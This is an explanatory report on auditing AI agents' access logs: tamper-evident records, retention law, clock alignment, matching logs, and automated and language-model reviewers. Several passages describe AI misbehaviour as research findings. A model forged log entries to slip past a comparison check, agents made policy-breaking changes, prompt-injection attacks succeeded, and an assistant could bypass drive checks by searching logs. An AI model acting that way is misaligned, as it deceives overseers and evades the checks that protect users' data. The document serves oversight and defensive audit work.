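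Shaw tested both settings through the software that applies them, in 15 runs in which the database, the decision point or a cache crashed. With fail-closed, the client refused 364 of 6,163 calls, and every call that ran had a recorded "allow". Shaw tested fail-open with rules that monitor calls but never block them. All 5,647 calls ran, and each left a decision in the chain, a gap marker or both.

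Sixty-five calls had both a marker and a decision on record, because the client stopped waiting and wrote the marker before the decision point saved its decision. An auditor who added up the checked and unchecked calls would count these 65 twice. Shaw suggests linking the marker to the late decision.

Failing closed is the right choice when an unchecked action would be hard to undo, such as a payment, an e-mail outside the company or a read of a Heron file. However, it also means that a fault in the log stops the work. During Shaw's database crashes, the decision point refused most requests for about 20 seconds. An attacker who could fill the log's storage could stop every agent that depended on the log.

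With fail-open, the same attacker could get calls through without any check. Fail-open is therefore defensible only if an unchecked call could do little harm, or if another control still applies and keeps its own record. Maria's assistant could reasonably keep reading her calendar during an outage if the calendar service checked her permissions and logged each read. A hospital might also accept a gap in the log if stopping an agent would delay urgent care. The choice can vary by tool: Shaw describes another system, Tracekit, that blocks some classes of tool during an outage and lets others run.

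A gap marker shows the auditor where to look, but the client writes it on the agent's side, so the absence of markers doesn't prove that every call had a decision. If there is a marker at 10:15, the auditor can still settle the claim about D-2 from the drive's complete log, because the policy behind that claim concerns reads. If a policy required a decision before every read, the marker would be evidence of a breach.

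The auditor should also check whether the system was set to fail open or closed during the run. Shaw's system fails open by default, even for roles whose rules are supposed to block calls, so a company that never changed the setting may have had less protection than its policy suggests.

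## How much content to keep, for how long, and what the law asks

A complete log of Maria's run contains a copy of much of what the assistant read. If the harness saves every prompt and tool result, the prices from Heron file 8841 are in the log from 10:06 onwards. The drive restricts that file to the Heron team, but other people can read the log, such as the engineers who maintain the harness and perhaps a supplier that hosts it.

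Even a log of access decisions can contain restricted text. The decision point that Shaw tested stores each call's input along with the policy version and the result of every rule. If the call sends an e-mail, its input may well include the message. Logs can also expose credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, lists logs among the widely accessible places where keys and tokens are often left unprotected.

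Keeping less content has a drawback too. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest what an agent did with their authority. Maria would find it hard to contest an accusation that her assistant leaked the Brandt discount if the company had kept only a hash of the e-mail.

### Four ways to store the content

The choices differ most in how well they support two company policies: D-2, on who may read Heron files, and L-1, on who may receive text derived from them. The table assumes that the log also identifies the files and that the Heron team history is available.

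| Stored form | Claim about reads (D-2) | Claim about reworded content (L-1) | What every log reader can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Can settle it | Can settle it | All the restricted text |
| Redacted text | Can settle it | Only if enough text remains to compare | Whatever the masking missed |
| Identifiers and hashes | Can settle it | Can rule out a path from the file, but cannot confirm a leak | Which items the agent used, and when |
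| Encrypted text, one key per event | Can settle it | Can settle it once the auditor has the keys | Only the unencrypted fields |

D-2 requires no content. For L-1, somebody has to compare the sentences, and a hash can't match reworded text. A hash can still confirm exactly what the assistant received, but only while the drive keeps that version of the file.

With redaction, the company must decide what to mask before anyone knows what the auditor will ask. Ben's e-mail might become "Brandt will pay [price], provided the contract is done before [date]." The masked text shows that a price reached Ben, but not whether it was the one in the Heron file. The masking program also has to recognise "a tenth less" as a price, or everyone who can open the log can read the discount.

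Zhao and colleagues advise that an independent record keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. That works well for a claim like D-2, which the company wrote down in advance. It helps less with questions nobody foresaw, which are the best reason to keep encrypted text for a while.

### Why a plain hash does not hide a short value

Although SHA-256 can't practically be reversed, anyone can guess a value, hash it and compare the result with the stored hash. If a log stores a discount of "10%" as a hash, a reader can find it by hashing every whole percentage from 0% to 100%, which takes at most 101 attempts. A modern graphics card can compute billions of these hashes per second, so it can try all ten billion ten-digit telephone numbers in seconds. Names, file titles and customer numbers also come from lists short enough to try.

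A keyed hash adds a secret key *k* to the calculation. The usual method is HMAC:

tag = HMAC(*k*, value).

A reader without the key *k* can't compute the tag for "10%", so they can't test the guess. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed hashes for the fixed identifiers in audit records. They would keep any full text that reviewers need in a separate store that is encrypted or has restricted access.

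The same value always produces the same tag under the same key. This lets an auditor match two entries about one file, but it also lets any reader count how often that file appears. Whoever holds the key can still test guesses about the value, so ordinary log readers shouldn't have it. The harness and the drive need to use the same key for their tags to match.

### Opening three records out of a thousand

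Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder splits each event in two. A small record holds an identifier, a sequence number, a hash of the content and a few readable details, such as the tool's name and the time. The recorder encrypts the content and stores it elsewhere. A hash chain covers only the small records, so an auditor can check the chain without reading any content.

All the encryption keys come from one master secret. The recorder derives a key *K*ₜ for each batch *t*, and from that a key for each event *i* in the batch:

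*K*ₜ = HKDF(*master*, *t*)

*k*ₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(*K*ₜ, *i*)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, and knowing one event's key does not help anyone find the batch key or another event's key.

Suppose an auditor wants to read events 212, 340 and 871 out of 1,000. The company derives the keys for those three events and hands over only those, so the other 997 contents stay encrypted. The auditor decrypts the three contents, hashes each one and compares it with the hash in the small record. The auditor then checks that each record belongs to its batch's published root.

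The auditor should choose the events, because the company could leave out any that reflect badly on it. Three records may be enough to contradict a claim, but to support a claim about D-2, the auditor has to account for every drive read between 10:12 and 10:25. If the file identifiers are in the encrypted part of the records, the auditor must open the records of all those reads.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the scheme protects the other events only if the audit is cooperative. If a court orders the company to hand over a batch key, that key opens every event in the batch. A company can also refuse to release any keys, which may leave a claim about L-1 undecidable. Because the content hash is a plain hash, a reader might also guess short, predictable content without the key. Adding a random value to each piece of content before hashing would prevent this.

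The design also lets a company delete content without breaking the hash chain, by destroying the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that deleting an event's key is not enough, because the company can derive it again from the batch key. Likewise, the company can recreate the batch key from the master secret. A company that wants to delete its logs month by month therefore needs a new master secret each month, or random batch keys that it can destroy separately. Destroying a batch key also makes every other event in that batch unreadable.

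### How much space the records take

Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a run with a thousand recorded transfers produces about half a megabyte of records, at about 512 bytes each, and that a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte daily.

Most companies would need far less. Suppose 200 employees each start ten runs a day, with 100 records per run. At 500 bytes per record, that is 100 megabytes a day, or about 18 gigabytes in six months, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

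Saving the full text takes more storage, partly because the harness resends much of the same text to the model at every step. A prompt of 50,000 tokens is roughly 200 kilobytes, so a run with 100 such prompts takes about 20 megabytes to save. Shah and Kathrotia avoid saving the same text repeatedly by having each record point to the stored text.

Screenshots from agents that work through a browser or desktop are much larger. A thousand of them take hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes, according to Shah and Kathrotia. If each of the 200,000 daily records in the example included a 500-kilobyte screenshot, the company would store 100 gigabytes a day and about 18 terabytes in six months.

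A hash can't replace a screenshot, because the page may have changed by the time of the audit and nobody can display it again. Shah and Kathrotia suggest saving only part of each image or only the changes between images, and masking personal data first. Cropping is risky in an access audit because a picture of the button the agent clicked doesn't show what else was on the screen, and the agent may have read all of it.

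### Who may read the log

The people who store the log don't need to read it. If they hold only encrypted text and somebody else holds the keys, neither can read an entry alone. Each release of a key should have its own log entry, with the auditor's name, the events covered and the reason.

Agents need the same restrictions on reading logs as people do. A company might well give an agent access to its logs to diagnose faults. If Maria's assistant could search a log of full prompts, it could find the Heron prices at 10:15 without contacting the drive. The drive's log would then show no breach, and D-2 would not cover the read unless the company had extended it to copies.

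### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has rules on logs for high-risk systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, such systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes that the logs must serve:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
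- helping the provider to monitor the system after its release
- helping the organisation that uses the system to monitor its operation

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the Article does not require cryptographic protection against tampering.

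Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, as Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a guide for operators, also explains. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other law, especially data protection law, can override this minimum. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

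Microsoft's standard retention of 180 days is slightly shorter than the six months Article 26 requires, because six calendar months always have at least 181 days. A company that relied on those entries to comply would need to export them or extend the retention period.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes.

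Maria's assistant is probably not a high-risk system, because Annex III covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that read job applications and ranked the applicants probably would be.

### Data protection and health records

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies whether or not an AI system is high-risk. It requires organisations to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It sets no general retention period. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, warns that logs of an AI system's decisions or recommendations about individuals are likely to be personal data.

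The GDPR still applies to a log that leaves out the e-mail text. Entries with Maria's name and the time of each search describe her working day, and they remain personal data if the company replaces her name with a keyed hash but holds the key. A company that collected the log to check the assistant would need a separate justification for using it to measure Maria's performance.

Whether destroying a key counts as erasure is unsettled. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can still be linked to a person. They offer key destruction as a practical mechanism and do not claim it satisfies the GDPR.

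Some sectors have their own rules. In the United States, the audit control standard in HIPAA's Security Rule requires healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle their patient data to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic health information. A hospital that logged its agent's reads but never looked at the log would fall short. The standard doesn't specify which fields to log or how long to keep the logs. HIPAA separately requires organisations to keep certain compliance documents for six years, and some apply that period to access logs too.

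### NIST's work on agents

NIST has not yet issued a standard for agent identity and authorization. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked in February for comments on a possible demonstration project, including on how to audit agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference announcement, reports more than 600 formal responses.

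The project belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). In mid-November 2026, NCCoE's web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's current term for AI). NCCoE had published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, but no draft project description. A second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October. The guidelines that NIST (2026) finalised in September cover a related subject, protecting access tokens from misuse.

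### Is Article 12 logging enough?

None of these laws or NIST documents identifies the records that would settle a particular access claim, such as the one about D-2. Zhao and colleagues argue that Article 12 requires recording but does not specify which records settle a claim or who must write them. They are replying to people who hold that a company whose logs meet the Article has what an auditor needs.

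The reply is convincing for Maria's case. A log could record the time and result of every search and still omit the revision of the Heron team list. Article 12 also doesn't require a second writer, though the agent's own log can't support the claim by itself. A company could reasonably treat unauthorised access as one of the risks its logs should reveal and choose the fields accordingly, but that would be its own choice.

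Technical standards may narrow the choice. As of September 2026, the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Such standards can specify common log fields, but each company still has to connect them to its own policies.

### A retention plan for Maria's company

The company could keep different parts of the log for different periods. This hypothetical plan assumes that the assistant is not a high-risk system.

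| Record | Kept for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, keyed hashes, times and decisions | One year | Auditors and the security team |
| Encrypted prompts, results and messages | 90 days | An auditor, for named events only |
| Content behind a stored memory | As long as the memory | An auditor, for named events only |
| Anything relevant to an open audit or dispute | Until it ends | The people handling it |

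The third row follows Shah and Kathrotia, who say the harness must keep the conversation turns behind a memory for as long as the memory exists. Otherwise, an auditor who found the Brandt discount in memory 7 two years later could not trace it to file 8841. If the company doesn't want to keep those turns that long, it can make the memory expire on the day it deletes them.

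## Carrying out the audit

In December, Maria's company decides to check what the sales assistant read on the shared drive in November 2026. Policy D-4, version 1, extends the Heron rule to every project. An agent may read a file in a project folder for an employee only while that employee is on the project's team list. The claim to be checked is that every read of a project file the assistant made on the drive that month met this policy. A search that returned text from three files counts as three reads. All the figures for the month are hypothetical.

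### Collecting the logs

The auditor should get each log from the people who run the system that wrote it. In the law firm example, Zhao and colleagues have the identity team export the log of grants and the IT department export the mail gateway's log, while the agent's operator supplies only the agent log. If the operator collected every log, it could delete the record of a read from both the drive's log and its own, and the two logs would still match.

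The auditor also needs to know what filter was used for each export and when the export was run. A filter on the assistant's name would miss reads under a service account, and an export run at midnight on 30 November would miss entries that take hours to appear. It is safer to export an extra day on each side of the month and discard the surplus once the clocks are aligned. The auditor then checks the drive's log for signs of gaps, such as missing sequence numbers or a change to the audit settings, because the verdict depends on that log being complete.

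For November, the drive's log contains 12,480 reads of project files, and the agent log contains 12,431. The auditor also has the drive's folder history, the directory's history of every team list and the authorization server's record of tokens.

### Aligning the clocks

The two logs can be compared in time if some calls appear in both. Suppose the harness sent a request at time *d* and received the answer at time *c*, both by its own clock, and the drive logged the read at time *s* by its clock. The read happened somewhere between *d* and *c*, so the drive's clock is ahead of the harness's by an amount *θ* with

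*s* − *c* ≤ *θ* ≤ *s* − *d*.

Suppose the harness sent a request at 10:14:07.3 and got the answer at 10:14:07.9, and the drive logged the read at 10:13:27.8. The drive's clock is then between 39.5 and 40.1 seconds slow. Another call might give a range of 39.8 to 40.6 seconds. The error must fall within both ranges, so it is between 39.8 and 40.1 seconds. A few hundred calls usually narrow the range much further. Clocks drift, so the auditor should repeat the calculation for each day or hour.

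This method relies on the times in the agent log. For the drive and the directory, the auditor can use the order of events instead. The drive cannot have loaded revision 118 of the Heron list before the directory created it. If the directory logged creating it at 10:12:00 and the drive logged loading it at 10:11:25, the drive's clock is at least 35 seconds behind the directory's.

### Matching in both directions

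The auditor looks for a matching entry in the agent log for each entry in the drive's log, to find reads that the harness left out. The auditor also looks for a matching entry in the drive's log for each entry in the agent log, to find reads that the harness recorded but that may not have happened. Financial auditors call these tests of completeness and occurrence, and Zhao and colleagues apply both to agents.

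The auditor can match most entries by their correlation identifier. Where it is missing, the auditor can match on the user, the file, its version and the time, allowing for differences between the clocks. Each drive entry should match only one agent entry, because otherwise a false agent entry that copies a genuine one can pass. Dai and colleagues gave a model their comparison rules and asked it to insert false passages into agent logs. The comparison caught all 65 passages that the model wrote itself, but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because it checked only that the sentence existed in the outside log. When each outside entry could be matched only once, the comparison caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

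Some mismatches are harmless, and the auditor should list the acceptable explanations before starting, because an auditor who can add exemptions after seeing the results can also explain away a real omission. On one set of 115 unaltered logs, Dai and colleagues' comparison flagged 37 when it used only the exemptions they had named in advance, and only one after they added more. Most of the 37 had the same innocent cause.

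In November, 12,402 reads match. That leaves 78 entries that only the drive has and 29 that only the agent log has.

### Judging each read again

For each matched read, the auditor looks up which folder the file was in, whom the assistant was acting for, and whether that person was on the team under the revision in force when the drive released the content. The auditor does not treat the drive's "allow" as evidence that the read was permitted, because the audit checks that decision.

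Of the 12,402 matched reads, 12,371 conform and nine breach D-4. In seven, the search index was still using a team list from before the employee's removal. In the other two, the drive had reused a stored permission answer. All nine reads happened at least 50 seconds after the removal, and the clocks are aligned to within a second, so clock error can't explain the breaches.

The remaining 22 entries lack a permission version because they come from the drive's preview service, which does not record the revision it used. For 19 of them, the employee was on the team for days before and after the read, so the read conforms whichever revision applied. The other three reads are undecidable because they happened in the same minute as a removal, and neither log is precise enough to show which came first.

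### Entries without a counterpart

Of the 78 reads that only the drive recorded, 46 date from one afternoon, when a harness process crashed before saving its entries. The drive's entries identify the assistant, the user and the file, so the auditor can judge whether each read was allowed without the agent log. One of the 46 was a breach, which an audit based on the agent log alone would have missed.

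Another 21 entries belong to a different agent that used the same service account. The auditor can identify it from the authorization server's record, which links each token to the agent that received it. The last 11 entries contain only the name of the service account, with no token or user, so the auditor can't tell who made these reads or for whom.

Of the 29 reads that appear only in the agent log, 17 came from the harness's cache, so the assistant never contacted the drive and the claim does not cover them. Eight were requests that the harness logged as reads when it sent them, just as the drive was restarting. The drive's log is complete for those minutes and shows that it released nothing. The last four came late on 30 November, too late for the first export. A second export contains all four, and they conform.

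| Entries | Number | Conform | Breach | Undecidable | Not covered by the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, with permission version | 12,380 | 12,371 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Matched, without permission version | 22 | 19 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Drive only | 78 | 45 | 1 | 11 | 21 |
| Agent log only | 29 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 12,509 | 12,439 | 10 | 14 | 46 |

The ten breaches contradict the claim. Without them, the auditor could not have reached a verdict, because nobody could classify 14 of the reads. The auditor's report should list the missing information that would have made it possible to classify them, namely the user behind each request under the service account and more precise times from the preview service. It should also mention the crash that lost 46 entries.

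Ten breaches in a month is a rate of less than 0.1%, which the company may find tolerable. If so, it should add a tolerance to the policy, such as a few minutes for the index to catch up, before the next audit, but it can't apply that tolerance retroactively to November.

### Why a random sample is weak

Checking 12,000 reads sounds like a lot of work, and an auditor might prefer to examine 500 at random. If a share *p* of all reads are breaches, the probability that *n* random reads include at least one is

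1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one read in 1,000 is a breach, a random sample of 500 reads has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, chance of including at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor needs to sample about 2,995 reads. November's breach rate was slightly lower, with ten breaches among 12,480 drive entries, so a random sample of 500 entries would have had about a 34% chance of including any of them.

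Sampling is less useful when breaches are rare. If there were one breach among 12,480 reads, an auditor would have to examine 11,856 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. A sample with no breaches can therefore show that breaches are probably uncommon, but it can't support a claim about every read.

A program can do the matching and the team lookups for a policy like D-4, so the auditor has little reason to sample. Sampling makes more sense when a person has to read the text, for example to decide whether the assistant used a customer's e-mail for another account. Even then, the auditor should first select the reads most likely to be wrong, such as those within an hour of a removal, and then add a random sample of the rest.

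### Testing with planted documents

Logs cover only the situations that arose during the month. If nobody left a project team in November, the logs contain no evidence of whether the drive still gives access to someone who has just left. The company can create that evidence by planting a document. A tester puts an invented price list for a non-existent customer in a restricted folder, then asks the assistant for those prices on behalf of an employee who is not on the team.

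The drive's log shows whether the drive returned any of the document. The assistant's answer is less reliable, because the assistant may read something without mentioning it. Like the paired Approve and Reject runs, the test needs a second run, in which the assistant makes the same request on behalf of a team member and retrieves the document. Without it, the tester can't rule out that the index never loaded the document.

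Suppose the drive returns the document in none of 300 trials. By the same reasoning as for the replays of Maria's run, the 95% upper bound on the true probability of a retrieval is

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or just under 1%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.

A bound of 1% is not very reassuring. If the assistant makes 2,000 searches a month that match a file its user isn't allowed to read, a 1% failure rate would mean 20 releases a month. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 2,995 clean trials, calculated in the same way as for the sample.

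The calculation also requires independent trials. Repeating one query 300 times in a minute against the same copy of the index is closer to one trial than to 300. The tester should vary the documents, the wording, the accounts and, above all, the timing. Most of November's breaches happened while the index was out of date, so a test that began the day after a removal would have missed them however often the tester repeated it. A better test removes an account from a team and sends the requests at random times over the next 15 minutes. The bound then applies only to requests made within 15 minutes of a removal.

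The same trials also test the logs, since each attempt should leave an entry with the right user, file and decision. To test the auditor, Zhao and colleagues suggest planting known violations, deleting some of the fields or records, and counting how often the auditor reaches the right verdict, including "undecidable" where that is correct. They have not yet run such a test.

### Rules that a program can check

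To judge thousands of reads automatically, someone has to write the policy in a form that a program can apply. Kekatos and colleagues use a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. In that language, D-4 would look roughly like this:

□ ∀*u*, *f*, *p*: read(*u*, *f*) ∧ in(*f*, *p*) → (¬removed(*u*, *p*) S added(*u*, *p*)).

The box means "at all times", and S means "since". The formula requires that whenever the assistant reads a file *f* in project *p* for user *u*, somebody has already added *u* to the team and nobody has removed *u* since.

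Kekatos and colleagues tested how well such rules work on existing records. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device's settings. They then replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against temporal rules, so they didn't need to run any agent again.

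In the AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, which makes them nearly useless there.

The false alarms were mostly due to information missing from the records. The records contained no approvals, so a rule requiring approval for every payment flagged every payment, and a simple list of risky tool names would have worked as well. They also lacked timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote short logs of their own to test policies about elapsed time. Under a rule that consent expires after 24 hours, MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours.

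The rules also depend on how the program classifies each tool. An early version treated "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, so it misclassified Slack tools. It also classified some read-only tools as approval or payment tools. Fixing both errors raised the share of attacks flagged from 61.6% to 70.1% and slightly reduced false alarms. An auditor should check the list of tools by hand before trusting the output.

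Some breaches leave no trace in the sequence of actions. On R-Judge, a collection of records in which the harm often lies in what a text means, the rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that general rules like these can pick out runs for a person to review but shouldn't block actions automatically.

### Which fields make the difference

*CatchBench* (2026) points out that an audit method's low score could result from either a poor method or a record with too little information, and that the score alone doesn't show which. Kekatos and colleagues separated the two causes by applying the same payment rule to the banking runs and giving it more fields from the record at each step.

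| Fields in the record | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Also the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Also a trusted source for the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Also approvals | Not testable: none in 1,545 runs | Not testable |
| Also times and states | Not testable: no timestamps | Not testable |

Including the recipient field nearly halved the false alarms but lowered the detection rate by nine percentage points. With this field, the rule could let through payments to accounts that had appeared in the customer's earlier transactions.

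The source field made no difference on these runs, but it matters when someone tampers with the evidence, because an attacker can forge fields that state where a value came from. In a test by Kekatos and colleagues, accepting a value only from the answer to a lookup the agent had issued stopped such a forgery.

The last two rows are the most relevant to an access audit, because D-4 could not be tested on such records either. Kekatos and colleagues drew up their list of twelve fields to close such gaps.

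### Letting a language model read the logs

A language model can read a month of prompts and results, which is too much for people to read, and check them against rules that can't be written as a formula, such as "Use a customer's e-mail only for work on that customer's account". Since at least 2025, researchers have measured how well models find faults in agents' logs.

Two benchmarks from that year are the usual starting points. Who&When contains failed runs by groups of agents and tests whether a method can identify the agent and step that caused each failure. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of its three original methods found the step in 14.2% of cases. TRAIL contains logs in which people have marked the errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that models that read a whole log in one prompt reached a location accuracy of at most 0.546 out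 of 1.

Results have improved since then, mainly through better methods of reading. When the recent model GLM-5.2 reads a Who&When log in one go, it still finds the right step in only 17.9% of cases. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 52.7% with the same model. The method works out which earlier results each step used, then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. On a newer collection, Who&When Pro, DeFA reached 80.3%, compared with 69.7% for a single reading. On TRAIL, newer models with a single prompt did no better than the original ones, and the best results came from judging each part of the log separately. Lineage records like those in Shah and Kathrotia's 240-run test directly supply the links between steps that DeFA has to infer.

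Scores of this kind can mislead. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always picks the last step as the point of failure, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their collection of runs. Most of those agents had failed by giving up, and by convention such failures are labelled at the last step. Several published methods still beat such rules on other collections, so their scores partly reflect real skill.

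Finding the step where a task went wrong is also different from noticing a breach in a run that went smoothly. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), agents handled airline and retail requests. In 11 of the runs that people checked, the agent had changed data in breach of the policy, for example by cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. A model that read the conversations passed 10 or 11 of these runs, even when it had the policy document. The strongest model passed six without the document. With it, the model caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

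A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred. The rule had an advantage because the benchmark specified which tasks called for a change. A company would have to get that information from its own policy, as D-4 does with the team list. Im's first model also gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a run twice, so consistent answers are not evidence that a model is right.

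Other models have done better on more obvious harm. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 examine every action in 149 runs of office tasks. It flagged 81.5% of the unsafe runs and 11.8% of the safe ones. More than half of the 149 runs were unsafe, but unsafe runs should be rare in a company. If 10 of 10,000 runs were unsafe, the same rates would produce about eight correct flags and 1,179 false ones. A reviewer would have to open nearly 150 flagged runs, on average, to find one that was unsafe.

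### What the model needs to see

How well a model detects faults depends heavily on what it receives and what the auditor asks it to do. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk. A model that saw only the request and the final reply had no real ability to detect four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. When the same model had to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

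More detail can also lead a model to raise more false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same compliance tasks with shorter or longer accounts of the work. The models nearly always found the real errors, but longer accounts led some of them to reject more correct work.

Even a careful reader of the assistant's prompts and results will miss a breach if the deciding fact is recorded elsewhere. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes breaches that depend on facts the agent never saw, such as a person's status or an earlier event. Maria's removal from the Heron team is one such fact. A model that reads only the prompts and results cannot tell that the 10:14 search came after her removal, so the auditor has to supply the team history as well.

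When a company adds a policy after the runs have finished, a model has to read every log again to check it. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise each run once, without knowing the policies, and then used only the summaries to check later policies. On eight sets of policies, a small model did at least as well with the summaries as with the full logs, and clearly better on four. For long runs and eight policies, this took about a fifth as much text processing as rereading the logs for each policy.

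The summaries helped the small model most when a policy described an action in ordinary words without naming the tool. On one set of policies that combine several facts, such as a ban on e-mailing anyone the user had not mentioned, the small model with the summaries beat a larger model with the full logs. On another set, which required counting orders and adding up amounts, the larger model did better. For some policies about a single action, a program that extracted names and amounts by fixed rules did better. The summaries also missed evidence in long tool results and in the text of messages, where an auditor would look for leaked prices. The company should therefore keep the original logs for at least as long as it may need to check a new policy.

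A model is probably most useful in November's audit for explaining the entries that the matching left unexplained. For example, it could suggest that a crash caused the 46 missing entries from one afternoon, and the auditor could then look for the crash in the server's records. Dai and colleagues found that three models, given only the log, could name the fault a coding agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs. But all three overestimated how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points, and 4% to 15% of the passages they quoted were not in the material.

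A program can catch that last error by searching the log for each quotation and noting which system wrote the entry. The auditor should also treat the logs as untrusted text, because hidden instructions in a document meant for the assistant may still be there when the reviewing model reads it.
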